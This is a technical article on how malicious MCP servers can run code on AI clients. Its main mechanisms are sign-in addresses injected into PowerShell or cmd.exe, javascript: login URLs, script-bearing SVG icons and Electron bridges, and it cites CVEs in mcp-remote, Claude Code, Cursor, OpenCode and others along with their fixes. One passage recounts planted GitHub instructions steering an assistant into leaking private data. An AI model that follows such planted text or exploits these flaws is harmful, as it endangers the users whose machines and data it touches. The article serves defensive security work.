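# How malicious MCP servers can make AI clients run code: script injection and unsafe handling of server output

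## What an MCP client receives from a server, and how text becomes code

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. It lets an application query a database, search an issue tracker or edit files on a laptop through a program, called a server, that somebody else wrote. In July 2026, the project that maintains the standard reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main programming kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 16,000 public servers by August 2025. Community developers had written the vast majority of them, and the sites that listed them had no robust auditing process.

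Each connection carries text from an MCP server into the user's application. The application usually shows the text to the user or passes it to the language model, but sometimes part of the application executes it as code. In that case, an attacker who controls the server can run a program of their choice on the user's machine. This is called remote code execution.

### Application, server and transport

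The architecture overview by Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the AI application the "host" and uses "client" for the connector the host creates for each server. Visual Studio Code, for example, creates one connector for the error-tracking service Sentry's server and another for a server that reads local files. The distinction doesn't matter for most attacks, so "client" here means the whole application.

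Client and server exchange messages in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, over one of two transports. With the local transport, stdio, the client starts the server as a program on the same machine, and they exchange messages, one per line, through the program's standard input and output. With the remote transport, the server runs elsewhere and the messages travel over HTTP, the protocol of the web. Both transports use the same message format, so a local server can send most of what a remote server can.

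### One connection from start to finish

Suppose a remote weather server requires a login. The client first sends a request without credentials, and the server responds with "401 Unauthorized" and points to a metadata document. That document lists one or more authorization servers, which handle logins. The client picks one and fetches a second document from it, which gives the address of the login page. The client opens that page in a browser, the user logs in, and the client exchanges the resulting authorization code for an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies this sequence, which follows OAuth, the standard web sign-in procedure. Local servers skip it and read their credentials from the environment.

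In protocol versions up to November 2025, the client initialized the connection by sending an `initialize` request, and the server replied with its name, a description and some instructions. The July 2026 revision removed this handshake. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and a client that needs the server's details in advance can send a `server/discover` request. Because plenty of software predates the change, Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) describes how a client that supports both styles falls back to the old one.

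The client then requests the tool list. The weather server returns one tool, `get_weather`, with a description and a schema that requires a location. The client adds it to a registry of tools from every connected server, which the model reads. When the user asks about New York, the model picks the tool, the client sends the call, and the server returns a line of text with the temperature, which the client passes back to the model.

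The table lists what the server controls in this process. It draws on Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, *Overview* and *Discovery* (all 2026), and on Model Context Protocol (2025) for the older handshake.

| Step | What the server controls | What the client does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in (remote only) | Address of the metadata; `authorization_servers`; `issuer`; login, token and registration addresses; permissions to request; error text | Fetches the metadata addresses, opens the login address in a browser, sends codes to the token address, may display errors |
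| Initialization or discovery | Versions and capabilities; name, version and, in the older handshake, title, description, icons and website; `instructions`; caching hints | Chooses a version, displays the details, can pass the instructions to the model |
| Tool list | For each tool: `name`, `title`, `description`, `icons`, input and output schemas, `annotations`; paging and caching hints | Gives the tools to the model, displays titles and icons, checks data against the schemas, copies marked arguments into HTTP headers |
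| Tool call, if the server needs more input | A message and a form, or a web address; a state string; in older use, a request for text from the model | Shows the form, asks for consent before opening the address, returns the state string |
| Tool result | Text, images, audio; links to files and embedded files with name, type and address; structured data; error codes, messages and data | Passes content to the model, may display it, checks structured data against the schema |
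| Resources and prompts | File contents, database records, prompt templates, with names, descriptions and icons | Supplies them to the model or the user |
| Interface pages | HTML | Renders the page in a sandboxed frame |
| At any time | Change notices, progress and log messages; from local servers, free text on the error stream | Fetches the changed list; may capture or forward the text |

The interface pages are part of MCP Apps, an optional extension to the core protocol. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists it as one of two official extensions in the July revision.

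The protocol does little to ensure that any of this is true. A server reports its own name, and nobody verifies it. Zhao and colleagues describe a hostile server called `official-paypal-server` listed in a user's settings beside the real PayPal server. The model may mistake the hostile server for the real one. Schema checks offer limited protection because the server writes the output schema that the client uses to check the server's data. A schema can also require a string without restricting its contents. For sign-in metadata, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard a document whose `issuer` differs from the address that led to it. This stops a site from posing as another login service, but an attacker who runs both the MCP server and the login service can give the correct `issuer` and put hostile content in another field.

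The first three rows of the table all come before any tool call. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), from the software security company JFrog, describes an attack at this stage. A crafted login address ran code during sign-in through mcp-remote, a helper that links local-only clients to remote servers. MCP's maintainers recommend that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but by the time a client asks for that approval, it has already processed the server's login addresses, name, icons and tool descriptions. The danger therefore comes from any server response, meaning anything the server sends at any step, and not only from the results of tool calls.

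### Interpreters, injection and escaping

Text becomes code only when an interpreter, a component that acts on text as instructions, processes it. Interpreters include shells, the programs behind command-line windows; HTML renderers, which turn a web page's source into a display and run the scripts in it; and code evaluators, functions that execute a string as program text. The JSON parser that first reads a server's message is not an interpreter in this sense, because it only turns the message into strings and numbers.

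Suppose a server offers a tool with the name `notes; date`. The client saves the name in a settings file, and nothing happens, because the file now holds eleven more characters. Later the client writes the name to a log by way of the shell. It builds a command by joining `echo`, which prints text, to the name:

`echo notes; date`

A shell treats a semicolon as the end of one command and the start of another, so it prints "notes" and then runs a second program, `date`, which prints the day and time. The string is the same in both uses, and only the component that reads it has changed. This is command injection, in which a shell reads data placed in a command as part of the command itself. Here it let the server choose a program that ran on the user's machine.

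The usual fix is escaping, which rewrites or encloses special characters so that the interpreter treats them as plain data. With the name in quotation marks, `echo 'notes; date'` prints `notes; date` and runs nothing else. A name that contains a quotation mark could close the quotation early, so the escaping has to handle that character too, and the rules differ between shells. It is more reliable to avoid the shell by having the client start `echo` directly and pass the name as a separate argument, because then nothing treats the semicolon as special.

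The tool name in this example goes against the protocol's recommendation that names contain only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. But a client may still accept such a name, and titles and descriptions are free text by design.

Script injection, or XSS, is the same mistake with a web page as the interpreter. A semicolon has no special meaning in ordinary HTML text, but angle brackets do. If a client inserts a tool description straight into its window and the description contains `<b>notes</b>`, the word "notes" appears in bold because the renderer has treated the server's data as markup. Markup can also carry JavaScript. Escaping turns `<` into `&lt;`, which the renderer displays as an ordinary bracket. Each interpreter has its own special characters, so text made safe for a shell may still be dangerous in a page.

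Escaping does not help when the whole value is an instruction. If a web address begins with `javascript:` instead of `https:`, a browser runs the rest as code. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* therefore requires clients to accept only web schemes for login addresses and forbids opening those addresses through a shell. Icons can also carry code, because SVG, a common image format, permits embedded JavaScript. The specification lets clients refuse such file types or clean them before display.

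A language model, like an interpreter, may follow instructions it finds in its input. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, that a model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands it should obey. A model has no equivalent of the quotation marks in `echo 'notes; date'`, which stop the shell from running `date`. If the model also has a tool that runs commands, planted text can lead to code execution even when every conventional interpreter in the client handles its input correctly.

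### Which attacks belong to the subject

This section covers code that runs on the client's side because of what a server sent. The client's side includes the application, its windows and any helper program that relays messages for it on the user's machine. A script that runs in a window counts as code even if it never reaches a shell, because it can act with the window's privileges. The server may be malicious from the start, or an attacker may have hijacked it later. JFrog's researchers add a third case, in which the server is legitimate but the client reaches it over unencrypted HTTP and someone on the same local network alters the traffic.

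A local server that is itself malware is a separate problem from unsafe handling of server output. The client starts a local server as a program, normally with the user's own privileges, so the attacker's code is running before the server sends any message. The MCP maintainers call this "Local MCP Server Compromise" and recommend that clients show the user the exact startup command, obtain consent, and restrict what the new program can access. Whether a client should trust startup commands in its configuration at all is a separate dispute. Much of the taxonomy in Zhao and colleagues covers local servers whose startup routine or tools contain malicious code, and their threat model assumes a correctly implemented client. One entry does involve unsafe handling of server output, since it describes sign-in metadata that contains executable commands and works only if the client fails to check the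 field. If the client confines a malicious local server to a sandbox, the malware also has a reason to send hostile responses, because a flaw in how the client handles them could let it escape.

In attacks on a server through its own inputs, text travels in the opposite direction, from the client to the server, and the server pastes it into a command. The mechanism is the same as in `notes; date`, but the faulty code is in the server and has to be fixed there, which is why the specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. With a local server, both kinds of attack damage the same laptop, so the way to tell them apart is by whose output reached whose interpreter.

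Data theft without code execution is the hardest related attack to distinguish from code execution, because it uses many of the same fields. A tool's input schema can request more information than the tool needs, and the model may supply it. Sign-in metadata can point to addresses inside a company's network, and a client that fetches them may expose internal services or cloud credentials. Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers planted instructions in public GitHub repositories. A developer's assistant read the instructions through an MCP tool and used a second tool to send out private data. This was data theft only, because none of the attackers' code ran on the developer's machine. If the second tool had been a shell, the same instructions could have led to code execution.

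## Sign-in addresses handed to the operating system

More than one attack on clients has begun with the login address. In July 2025 JFrog published an attack on the helper program mcp-remote. By JFrog's account, this was the first time a remote MCP server had achieved full remote code execution on a client's machine in realistic conditions. Other researchers later found the same or a similar weakness in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cherry Studio, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf, and in 2026 in OpenCode. Each of these programs passed an address meant for the browser to a component that could do more than open web pages.

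### How a client learns where to log in

Most applications that use OAuth know their login service in advance. An online shop with a "Log in with Google" button has Google's address in its code. The developers of an MCP client can't build in every address, because users add servers the developers don't know about, so the client has to get the login page's address from each server.

The client gets the sign-in address by reading two metadata documents. The first, at `/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource` on the MCP server, lists the login services. The second, at `/.well-known/oauth-authorization-server` on the chosen login service, gives the login address in a field called `authorization_endpoint`. A legitimate server would put something like `https://login.example.com/authorize` in that field. The client adds parameters such as `response_type=code` and opens the resulting address.

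Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* argues that this discovery step exposed clients to a threat that had never been widespread in OAuth. Whoever runs a malicious MCP server chooses the login service, and so controls nearly the whole address. The attacker can point it at a fake login page, which users may trust because they already trust the server. Checking the form of the address won't prevent this kind of phishing. To run code, the attacker also needs the client to open the address unsafely.

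A client that runs inside a web page can open the login page with an ordinary browser function. A malicious server can abuse this function by supplying a `javascript:` address, but the result is script injection in the page. Command-line tools and desktop programs have to ask the operating system to start a browser, and the operating system's methods for opening things can do much more than open a web page.

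### What "open this address" does on Windows

Python has a function for opening a browser in its standard library. Programs written in JavaScript or TypeScript that run outside a browser, in the Node.js environment, have no such function, and many AI clients are programs of this kind. Their developers often use a small package called `open`, on which tens of thousands of other packages depend, according to Obsidian. The client calls `open(address)` and the package does whatever the platform requires. On Windows, the versions at issue here started PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell and scripting language, with a line of this form:

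`Start "https://login.example.com/authorize?response_type=code"`

`Start` is short for `Start-Process`, which runs a program if it is given one. It opens anything else with the program that handles that type, which for a web address is the default browser.

The double quotes stop a semicolon from splitting the line, like the quotation marks that made the tool name `notes; date` harmless, but they don't stop PowerShell from running commands inside them. Between double quotes, PowerShell runs whatever is inside the brackets of `$(...)` and replaces the whole expression with the output. So `"It is $(Get-Date)"` prints "It is" and then the current date and time, while `'It is $(Get-Date)'` prints exactly those characters, because PowerShell treats everything between single quotes as plain text. If a malicious server wrote the text between the double quotes, it can choose the command that PowerShell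 runs.

The dollar sign and round brackets are all legal in a web address, so a program that only checks whether the string is a valid address will accept it.

Researchers knew about this kind of flaw years before MCP existed. GitHub Security Lab's *GHSL-2020-145* (2020) describes it in a similar package, Opener, which opened links through the older Windows shell `cmd.exe` but used no shell on macOS or Linux. Although Opener was meant to run commands, GitHub's researchers considered it a security issue if a crafted address could run an arbitrary command when the caller only wanted to open a browser.

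A month before that advisory, `open` had itself switched to PowerShell on Windows to improve reliability (tim-stasse and Sorhus, 2020, *Use PowerShell on Windows for improved reliability*). A user, tripodsan, later showed in *OS command injection on windows when opening urls* that, as a result, opening an address could also run a program, and asked for proper escaping. The package's maintainer, Sindre Sorhus, pointed to its documentation's warning that callers must clean untrusted input themselves. He called making the package entirely secure "almost impossible", but offered to accept improvements to the escaping.

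The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) dates that report to 2023. Version 11 of the package fixed the problem in November 2025, and NewReleases' *npm open 11.0.0* lists the change as "Fix PowerShell argument escaping". Between the report and the fix, developers of MCP clients adopted the package, which then regularly received addresses from unknown parties through MCP.

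### The path of the string through mcp-remote

In early 2025, Claude Desktop, Cursor and Windsurf could connect only to local servers, and documentation from Cloudflare and the login company Auth0 described mcp-remote as the workaround. A user adds an entry with the remote server's address to the client's settings file. When the user saves the file or restarts the client, the client starts mcp-remote, which contacts the server. JFrog traced the string from there.

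1. The malicious server answers the first request with "401 Unauthorized", and mcp-remote begins the sign-in procedure.
2. mcp-remote asks for the document that lists login services. JFrog's test server refused this request too. The code logged a warning and went on, treating the MCP server itself as the login service.
3. mcp-remote fetches the login service's metadata, with the attacker's string in `authorization_endpoint`. The JSON parser accepts it, since it is a well-formed string.
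4. mcp-remote registers itself with the login service, and the server accepts the registration so that the procedure continues.
5. A function from the official MCP programming kit for TypeScript passes the string to JavaScript's URL parser and adds the usual parameters to the result.
6. mcp-remote turns the parsed address back into text and calls `open`.
7. `open` puts the text into a `Start "..."` line, encodes the line in Base64 (a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits) and starts PowerShell with it.
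8. PowerShell decodes the line, runs any `$(...)` expression that it finds between the double quotes, and then carries out `Start`.

The encoding in step 7 keeps the line intact on its way to PowerShell, but it doesn't prevent injection, because PowerShell decodes the line and reads the original text as commands. `open` would have had to escape the address before the line was encoded, when it put the address between quotation marks.

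The URL parser in step 5 hindered the attack, though only by accident. It requires the string to have the form of an address and begin with a scheme, such as `https:`, but it accepts any scheme. JFrog's researchers first tried a `file:` address that named a program already on the machine. Windows ran the program, but they couldn't pass it any arguments, and most programs that come with Windows do little harm without them. They then pointed the address at a script on a network share, a folder that another computer offers over the network. That also worked, but Windows displayed a security warning first.

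In their third attempt, the researchers put a PowerShell expression in a web address, as in `http://example.com/[PowerShell expression]`, and PowerShell ran it without a warning. Passing arguments was still a problem, because commands separate them with spaces, and the URL parser either rejects a space or rewrites it as `%20`. They eventually found a form of address that the parser leaves unencoded, which let them run any command with any arguments.

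OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10 and lists versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 as vulnerable. Version 0.1.16 contains the fix. The score reflects an easy attack over the network that requires no account on the victim's machine and can cause harm beyond the vulnerable program. It is below the maximum partly because a user has to connect to a malicious server.

The attack was weaker on macOS and Linux, where `open` passes the address directly to the system's own launcher (also called `open` on macOS, and `xdg-open` on Linux). No shell reads the text, so an expression in brackets is not run. The launchers still accept `file:` addresses, however, so a malicious server could start an executable with limited control over its arguments. JFrog thought that full command execution might be possible with further research. Limited control would be enough for an attacker who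 had already got a harmful file onto the machine, for example through a download.

### Claude Code's successive fixes

Three days after JFrog's publication, the security company Veria Labs reported a related flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. Anthropic needed more than one attempt to fix it, and Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* (2025) reconstructs those attempts from the published program files.

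Version 1.0.53 already had a scheme check: it refused any login address that didn't begin with `http://` or `https://`. On Windows it then opened the address with this command:

`cmd.exe /c start "" [address]`

In `cmd.exe`, an ampersand separates one command from the next. Web addresses use ampersands too, to separate parameters, so a scheme check lets them through. Claude Code's developers had used a function that passes each argument separately, which is normally the right precaution, but the program receiving the arguments was itself a shell and read them as a command line.

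In version 1.0.54, Anthropic replaced `cmd.exe` with PowerShell:

`Start-Process "[address]"`

The code also set `shell: false`, which stops Node.js from starting a shell of its own but did not affect the shell that Claude Code started deliberately. The ampersand no longer worked, but PowerShell still evaluated expressions inside the double quotes, so Veria Labs adapted its attack to use such expressions.

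The final version uses no shell. It calls `rundll32`, a Windows utility that runs a function from a system library, and passes the address as an argument to the function that opens web addresses. Veria Labs judged that this change and the existing scheme check together removed the attack surface completely.

Anthropic paid a $3,700 bounty in late July 2025. Staff at HackerOne, the platform that received the report, had at first closed it as a duplicate, and Google later marked Veria Labs' report on Gemini CLI as a duplicate too. Several people evidently found the same flaw within a few weeks of one another.

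### The same call in other clients

Gemini CLI, Google's counterpart to Claude Code, passed the login address straight to the `open` package, and the string that Veria Labs had written for Claude Code worked there unchanged. Google dropped the package and wrote its own launcher, which still uses PowerShell but doubles any single quote in the address. PowerShell reads a doubled quote as a literal quote mark, so the address can't end the quotation early. Socket's *powershell-utils* documents a function that does the same, turning `it's a test` into `'it''s a test'`.

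Veria Labs accepted that the fix worked but didn't consider it very robust. It relies on a rule specific to one shell, and a developer who later changes the quotation marks or the shell could undo it without noticing. Qwen Code, a separate program built from Gemini CLI's code, inherited the flaw and then the fix. Google has since deprecated Gemini CLI. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Google did this instead of patching an unrelated flaw in how the tool installs plug-ins.

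Cherry Studio, a desktop program for using models from several companies, had the same fault from version 1.2.5 to 1.5.1. NVD's *CVE-2025-54074* (2025) records the fix in 1.5.2. The developers adopted `strict-url-sanitise`, a small library that Cloudflare had written for its own MCP client library. NVD's *CVE-2025-61591* describes command injection during sign-in in the code editor Cursor, up to version 1.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58062* (2025) describes the same problem in openmcp-client, a VS Code plug-in for MCP developers, before version 0.1.12, and attributes it to the `open()` call on Windows.

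The severity scores vary much more than the flaws do. The mcp-remote flaw scores 9.6, Cherry Studio's 7.7 and openmcp-client's 7.3. OSV's *GHSA-p6rm-483j-37jf* (2025) covers a flaw in the command-line client mcp-cli, in a function with the same name as the one that calls `open` in mcp-remote, and scores it 5.6 on one version of the CVSS scale and 2.9 on the next. The change of scale explains some of the spread, but the mcp-cli flaw was also rated as difficult to exploit and slight in its damage, while the mcp-remote flaw was rated as easy to exploit and severe. The slight damage rating seems hard to justify if an attacker's command runs on the user's machine, so the low score is a poor reason to patch mcp-cli last.

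### Addresses that open files

A client can avoid command injection and still run the attacker's code. Programs built with Electron, a framework for making desktop applications out of web pages, usually open links with `shell.openExternal`, and Python programs use `webbrowser.open`. Obsidian Security found neither function vulnerable to command injection, but both use the address's scheme to choose which program opens it. A `file:` address can open a file on the user's disk, and an `smb:` address can open one on a network share using SMB, the protocol Windows uses for shared folders. If the file is a program or a script, opening it may run it.

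Obsidian's researchers showed this in two code editors. Windsurf ran a local file during MCP sign-in, and VS Code ran a file from a remote share. The operating system often prompts the user to confirm before it opens such a file, though the researchers point out that people who see many warnings learn to click through them. Obsidian says some file types run without this prompt, including a type of macOS script and, until Microsoft withdrew support for it, an older Windows type.

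These attacks are relatively easy because the server only has to supply one address. Otherwise, a remote server would have to plant text that steers the model into misusing another tool. Obsidian describes this as usually very difficult because it requires a chain of steps and some knowledge of the victim's setup. Obsidian notified the vendors between June and August 2025, and most had released patches by the time it published its findings.

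### OpenCode in 2026

OpenCode is a popular open-source coding agent from the company Anomaly, with more than 218,000 stars on GitHub according to *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (Poireault, 2026). On 29 August 2026, more than a year after the mcp-remote advisory, the company Pillar Security privately reported nearly the same flaw in OpenCode. Anomaly fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33, and Pillar published its findings on 19 October. Versions 1.0.137 through 1.18.32 are vulnerable on Windows and on the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs inside Windows.

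The cause was again the `open` package. A fixed version had been available for about ten months, but OpenCode still used an older release, which put the login address into a PowerShell command without escaping it. WSL users were exposed even though OpenCode runs there as a Linux program, because the package used PowerShell to open the Windows browser.

According to The Hacker News, the flawed code runs only when the developer starts a sign-in, either by typing OpenCode's sign-in command or by making an equivalent request. Adding the server to the settings or opening a session doesn't trigger it. Once the sign-in starts, the attack needs no further action or consent. An attacker could also take over a legitimate server that the developer has already added, for instance by acquiring its domain name after the owner gives it up.

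Pillar rates the flaw critical and proposes a score of 9.8, slightly above the 9.6 for mcp-remote. The mcp-remote flaw arguably deserves the higher score, because mcp-remote contacted the server and began the sign-in by itself whenever the client started. With either flaw, a successful attack gives the server's operator the developer's own access to the machine.

The Hacker News describes macOS and Linux as unaffected because OpenCode opened the browser there without a shell. That is correct for the command injection but may not be for `file:` addresses, because OpenCode added its scheme check only in version 1.18.33 and JFrog had found that the same package could start executables on macOS and Linux.

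Anomaly shipped the repair as a routine change. The change described itself as a reorganisation of the code that launches the browser, and neither it nor the release notes mentioned security. Anomaly requested no CVE and published no advisory, on the ground that malicious MCP servers fall outside its threat model, although it had published advisories that year for other flaws through which OpenCode could run code. Security scanners compare installed software with public records of known flaws, so they will not flag the vulnerable versions. Users have to check the version number themselves. For those who can't upgrade at once, The Hacker News recommends removing any remote server they have not vetted. (OpenCode's sign-in had another weakness, in the page that shows the result of the login, but there the server's text ran as script in the browser.)

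### Which fixes stop which addresses

Developers have used three main fixes: a scheme check that accepts only `http:` and `https:` addresses, correct quoting, and launching the browser without a shell. The table shows how each fix handles the three kinds of address in the cases above, with placeholders for the attacker's path or command.

| Address from the server | Scheme check | Correct quoting | Launching without a shell |
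|---|---|---|---|
| `file:///[path to a program]` | Stops it | Fails: the system opens the file and may run it | Fails: the system opens the file and may run it |
| `file://[attacker's computer]/[share]/[script]` | Stops it | Fails, though Windows may warn the user | Fails, though the system may warn the user |
| `https://example.com/[shell syntax]` | Fails: the scheme is allowed | Stops it | Stops it |

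Claude Code 1.0.53 shows the failure in the bottom row. It checked the scheme, but an ordinary web address with an ampersand got past the check. Poireault reports that Pillar also found a scheme check insufficient for OpenCode, because the attack fits inside an address that begins with `https:`. OpenCode's developers added a scheme check in the version that fixed the flaw, but they closed the hole by also updating `open` to a release that quotes correctly.

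The failures in the upper rows happen because the launchers are meant to open local files. The first example in the `open` package's documentation on pkgstats opens a local picture in the default image viewer. Even with perfect quoting, PowerShell will pass a `file:` address to `Start` exactly as the server wrote it, and `Start` will open the file. Leaving out the shell doesn't prevent this, as the results on macOS and Linux show.

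Quoting and launching without a shell are not a sufficient defence, even together, because neither blocks file addresses. A scheme check combined with either one stops all three addresses. Launching without a shell is the better choice because quoting depends on the rules of a particular shell, and Claude Code's second attempt shows how changing the shell can replace one vulnerability with another. Pillar's researchers also recommend passing the address as an argument and keeping untrusted addresses out of shell commands entirely. MCP's security guidance now requires both a scheme check and a launch without a shell.

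The scheme check has to use a list of allowed schemes. Anthropic updated the MCP TypeScript SDK to refuse dangerous schemes such as `javascript:`, and Veria Labs called this the most effective single fix because it protected many clients at once, since they use the SDK. But a list of forbidden schemes stops only the ones its developers thought of. JFrog's final attack on mcp-remote used a nonexistent scheme, which a client that accepts only `http:` and `https:` would have refused.

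Launching a program without a shell can still be unsafe if the program that finally receives the address interprets it, a problem Claude Code's developers ran into twice. `cmd.exe` and PowerShell are shells no matter how carefully another program starts them. Obsidian Security goes further and recommends that developers write a launcher that can start only a browser, so that no address reaches the system's general opener.

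Another approach is to clean the address itself. Cherry Studio adopted the *strict-url-sanitise* library, which, according to its documentation on UNPKG, accepts only web schemes, rejects host names that contain shell syntax, and encodes special characters elsewhere, so that a dollar sign in a user name becomes `%24`. This combines a scheme check with something close to quoting. However, the encoding can make an address point to a different page. In one of the library's own examples, a space in a path becomes `%2520` instead of the usual `%20`, apparently because the library encodes the percent sign that the URL parser has just added. An encoder also cannot remove the ampersands between parameters without breaking the login, so a client that opened addresses through an unquoted `cmd.exe` line, as Claude Code once did, might still be at risk.

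## Server content that runs as script in the client's window

Many MCP clients have web-based interfaces that run in a browser tab or an Electron desktop app. These interfaces display text from servers and the model's answers based on it, so script injection can make a server's text run as if it were the page's own code.

What the attacker gains depends on the page. Script in a browser tab can read the user's conversations and login tokens and act in the user's name on that website, so the attacker may take over the user's account there. The script can't start a program on the computer unless it reaches a bridge, which is a component that has more power than the page and accepts requests from it. If the server's text runs as script in the page and that script reaches a bridge, the attacker may take over the whole machine.

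### Login addresses that run in the page

The login address was an easy field to attack here too. A client that runs in a browser tab opens the login page by calling a function such as `window.open` or by changing the page's own address. Either method runs a `javascript:` address as script.

Veria Labs found this weakness in June 2025 in use-mcp, a library that Cloudflare had just released for connecting web applications to MCP servers. The library passed the server's login address to `window.open` without checking it. The researchers changed a few lines in one of Cloudflare's example servers so that its metadata contained a login address of the form `javascript:[script]`. They then connected the server to Cloudflare's public playground for language models, and the script ran in a new window.

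Browsers separate websites by origin, the combination of scheme, host name and port. The new window had the same origin as the playground page that opened it, so the script could replace that page's contents. The same access could have let an attacker take over a visitor's session. Cloudflare paid a $550 bounty and released a fix 11 days after the report. By September, developers were downloading the library more than 36,000 times a week.

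Obsidian Security found the same mistake in Smithery, Lutra and Glue, three web services with built-in MCP clients. In its demonstrations, the script stole a cookie from a Smithery user, data from a Lutra user and a login token from a Glue user. An attacker with a session cookie or login token can often use the victim's account from another computer, without running anything on the victim's computer. All three companies fixed the flaw promptly.

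ChatGPT had nearly the same code, but the attack failed. Its Developer Mode lets users add their own MCP servers, and Veria Labs found that the page passed the server's login address straight to `window.open`. However, OpenAI had given the page a strict content security policy, which is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to limit which scripts the browser may run. The rule `script-src 'self'`, for example, allows only script files from the website itself, so the browser blocks code in a `javascript:` address. The policy also blocked the researchers' next attempt, a `data:` address, which contains a whole document within the address. The page's code was still unsafe, and a looser policy would have let the script run.

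Claude's web application resisted the attack for a different reason. Anthropic's server redirected the browser to the login address, and browsers do not run `javascript:` addresses that arrive in a redirect.

### Icons that carry script

The sign-in attack requires a server that asks the user to log in, but an icon can reach the client without a login. The November 2025 version of the protocol lets a server send an icon for itself and one for each tool, and clients that support icons display them as soon as they connect. Belt's *MCP SVG Icon Injection* describes how a malicious server could use these icons to run script before the user calls any tool.

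SVG images are text files that describe shapes, and they can contain JavaScript. MCP requires clients to reject icon addresses that begin with `javascript:` but allows `data:` addresses, so a server can put an entire SVG file, including its script, in the icon field. If the file is Base64-encoded, someone glancing at the server's message won't notice the script.

Whether the script runs depends on how the client puts the icon into its page. If the client uses an `<img>` element, the browser draws the shapes but doesn't run the script. If the client decodes the file and assigns the text to `innerHTML`, a property that turns a string into page elements, the SVG's event handlers can run. An event handler is JavaScript that the browser runs when something happens to an element. Belt attached one to an animation that started immediately and changed nothing visible. According to Belt, many filters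 remove script elements and the best-known event handlers but miss those that belong to animations.

Belt tried the icon in three clients. The first, a minimal browser client that Belt had written for the test, inserted icons through `innerHTML`, and the script ran for each icon. The second, Cursor, connected to the malicious server and loaded its three tools normally, but the script did not run. Belt credits two defences, DOMPurify and Trusted Types. DOMPurify is a library that removes dangerous elements and attributes from HTML. Trusted Types is a browser feature that makes a page reject ordinary strings in risky places such as `innerHTML` and accept only text that has passed through an approved function. Cursor's error console showed that the page had rejected the icon's script under Trusted Types.

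The third client, also Belt's own, was an Electron program with two of Electron's main protections switched off. The icons ran a command on the machine twice, once from the server's icon and once from a tool's, while the window looked normal.

The only released product in these tests blocked the attack. Belt argues that unsafe Electron settings occur in community MCP tools and cites a recorded flaw in MCP Manager for Claude Desktop, but Belt's comparison lists that flaw as command injection through a configuration file, so it is not evidence that any released client draws icons in the dangerous way. The tests do show that a client can follow the protocol's rules and still be vulnerable, because the rules let each client decide whether to clean SVG files. Anthropic defended that design when Belt reported the problem.

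### How a page reaches the machine in Electron

*Buzz to Boom* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Electron divides a program into processes. The main process runs in Node.js and can read files and start programs. Each window has a renderer process, which displays web content much as a browser tab does. The two exchange messages over named channels, which is called inter-process communication (IPC). When the renderer can't do something itself, such as save a conversation to disk, it sends a message, and a function in the main process carries out the request.

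The program's developers write a preload script that connects the two sides. It has access to the message channels and determines which functions the page can call. If a client's preload script offers `saveNote(text)`, which writes a note into one fixed folder, script injected into the page can call it as easily as the developers' own code can, because both run in the same page. The worst it can do with that function is fill the folder with unwanted notes. If the preload script offers `run(program)` instead, injected script can start any program on the machine.

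Three Electron settings determine how much access page script has to the user's machine. When on, `nodeIntegration` gives page script direct access to Node.js, including its functions for starting programs, so an attacker doesn't need a message channel. According to Electron's *Security*, it has been off by default since version 5. `contextIsolation` keeps the preload script and the page in separate JavaScript environments, and it has been on by default since version 12. Without it, page script can tamper with built-in functions that the preload script relies on, and may reach Node.js that way even when `nodeIntegration` is off. `sandbox` uses the operating system to restrict the whole page process. With all three set safely, injected script has the powers of a browser page plus whatever the preload script offers.

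That last part can be enough for an attack. Yu and colleagues built a tool that follows attacker-controlled data from one process to the next and ran it on 589 Electron applications. It found 23 previously unknown flaws of this kind, 22 of which led to command execution. The attacker in their study was a website with a link that opened the vulnerable program, so the figures do not measure how many MCP clients a malicious server could attack. But the researchers note that importing MCP servers is one of the features that commonly bring a remote server's response into such a chain.

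A VS Code flaw unrelated to MCP shows how a harmless-looking message can give script access to the machine even when the page process is sandboxed. STAR Labs' *Breaking Out of Restricted Mode* describes how, in April 2024, a researcher found that a crafted notebook file could run script in the frame where VS Code displays the notebook's output. This frame had no access to the message channels, so the script loaded an SVG file from the same folder into a second frame, using an address that VS Code treated as part of the program. Script in the SVG could then use the channels.

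Two of the messages were meant to read and write language files, but the main process did not check the path it received, so the script could write to any file the user could change. On Windows and macOS, the script created a file that VS Code tries to load whenever it opens a window, then requested a window reload. STAR Labs published the attack in May 2025. Microsoft had rated it low severity because it judged that code execution was no longer possible without extensive user interaction.

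### Six chains in five clients

Each of the following flaws turned, or could have turned, text in a client's page into a program running on the machine. ECharts and Mermaid, which appear in the table, are libraries that draw charts and diagrams from written definitions.

| Client and flaw | Entry point | Privilege gained | Bridge to the system | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, CVE-2025-58444 | Login address that begins with `javascript:` | Script in the Inspector's browser page, with access to a secret token | Local helper program that starts any command the page requests | Stricter address checks in 0.16.6 |
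| OpenCode, sign-in callback page | Error text from the login service | Script in a browser page served from the user's own machine | OpenCode's local interface, which can run shell commands | Escape the error text; the code was still vulnerable on 19 March 2026 |
| TUUI, CVE-2025-66562 | ECharts block in a chat message | Script in the desktop window | Message that starts processes | 1.3.4 |
| DeepChat, CVE-2025-67744 | Mermaid diagram | Script in the desktop window | Electron's message object, exposed to the page | 0.5.3 |
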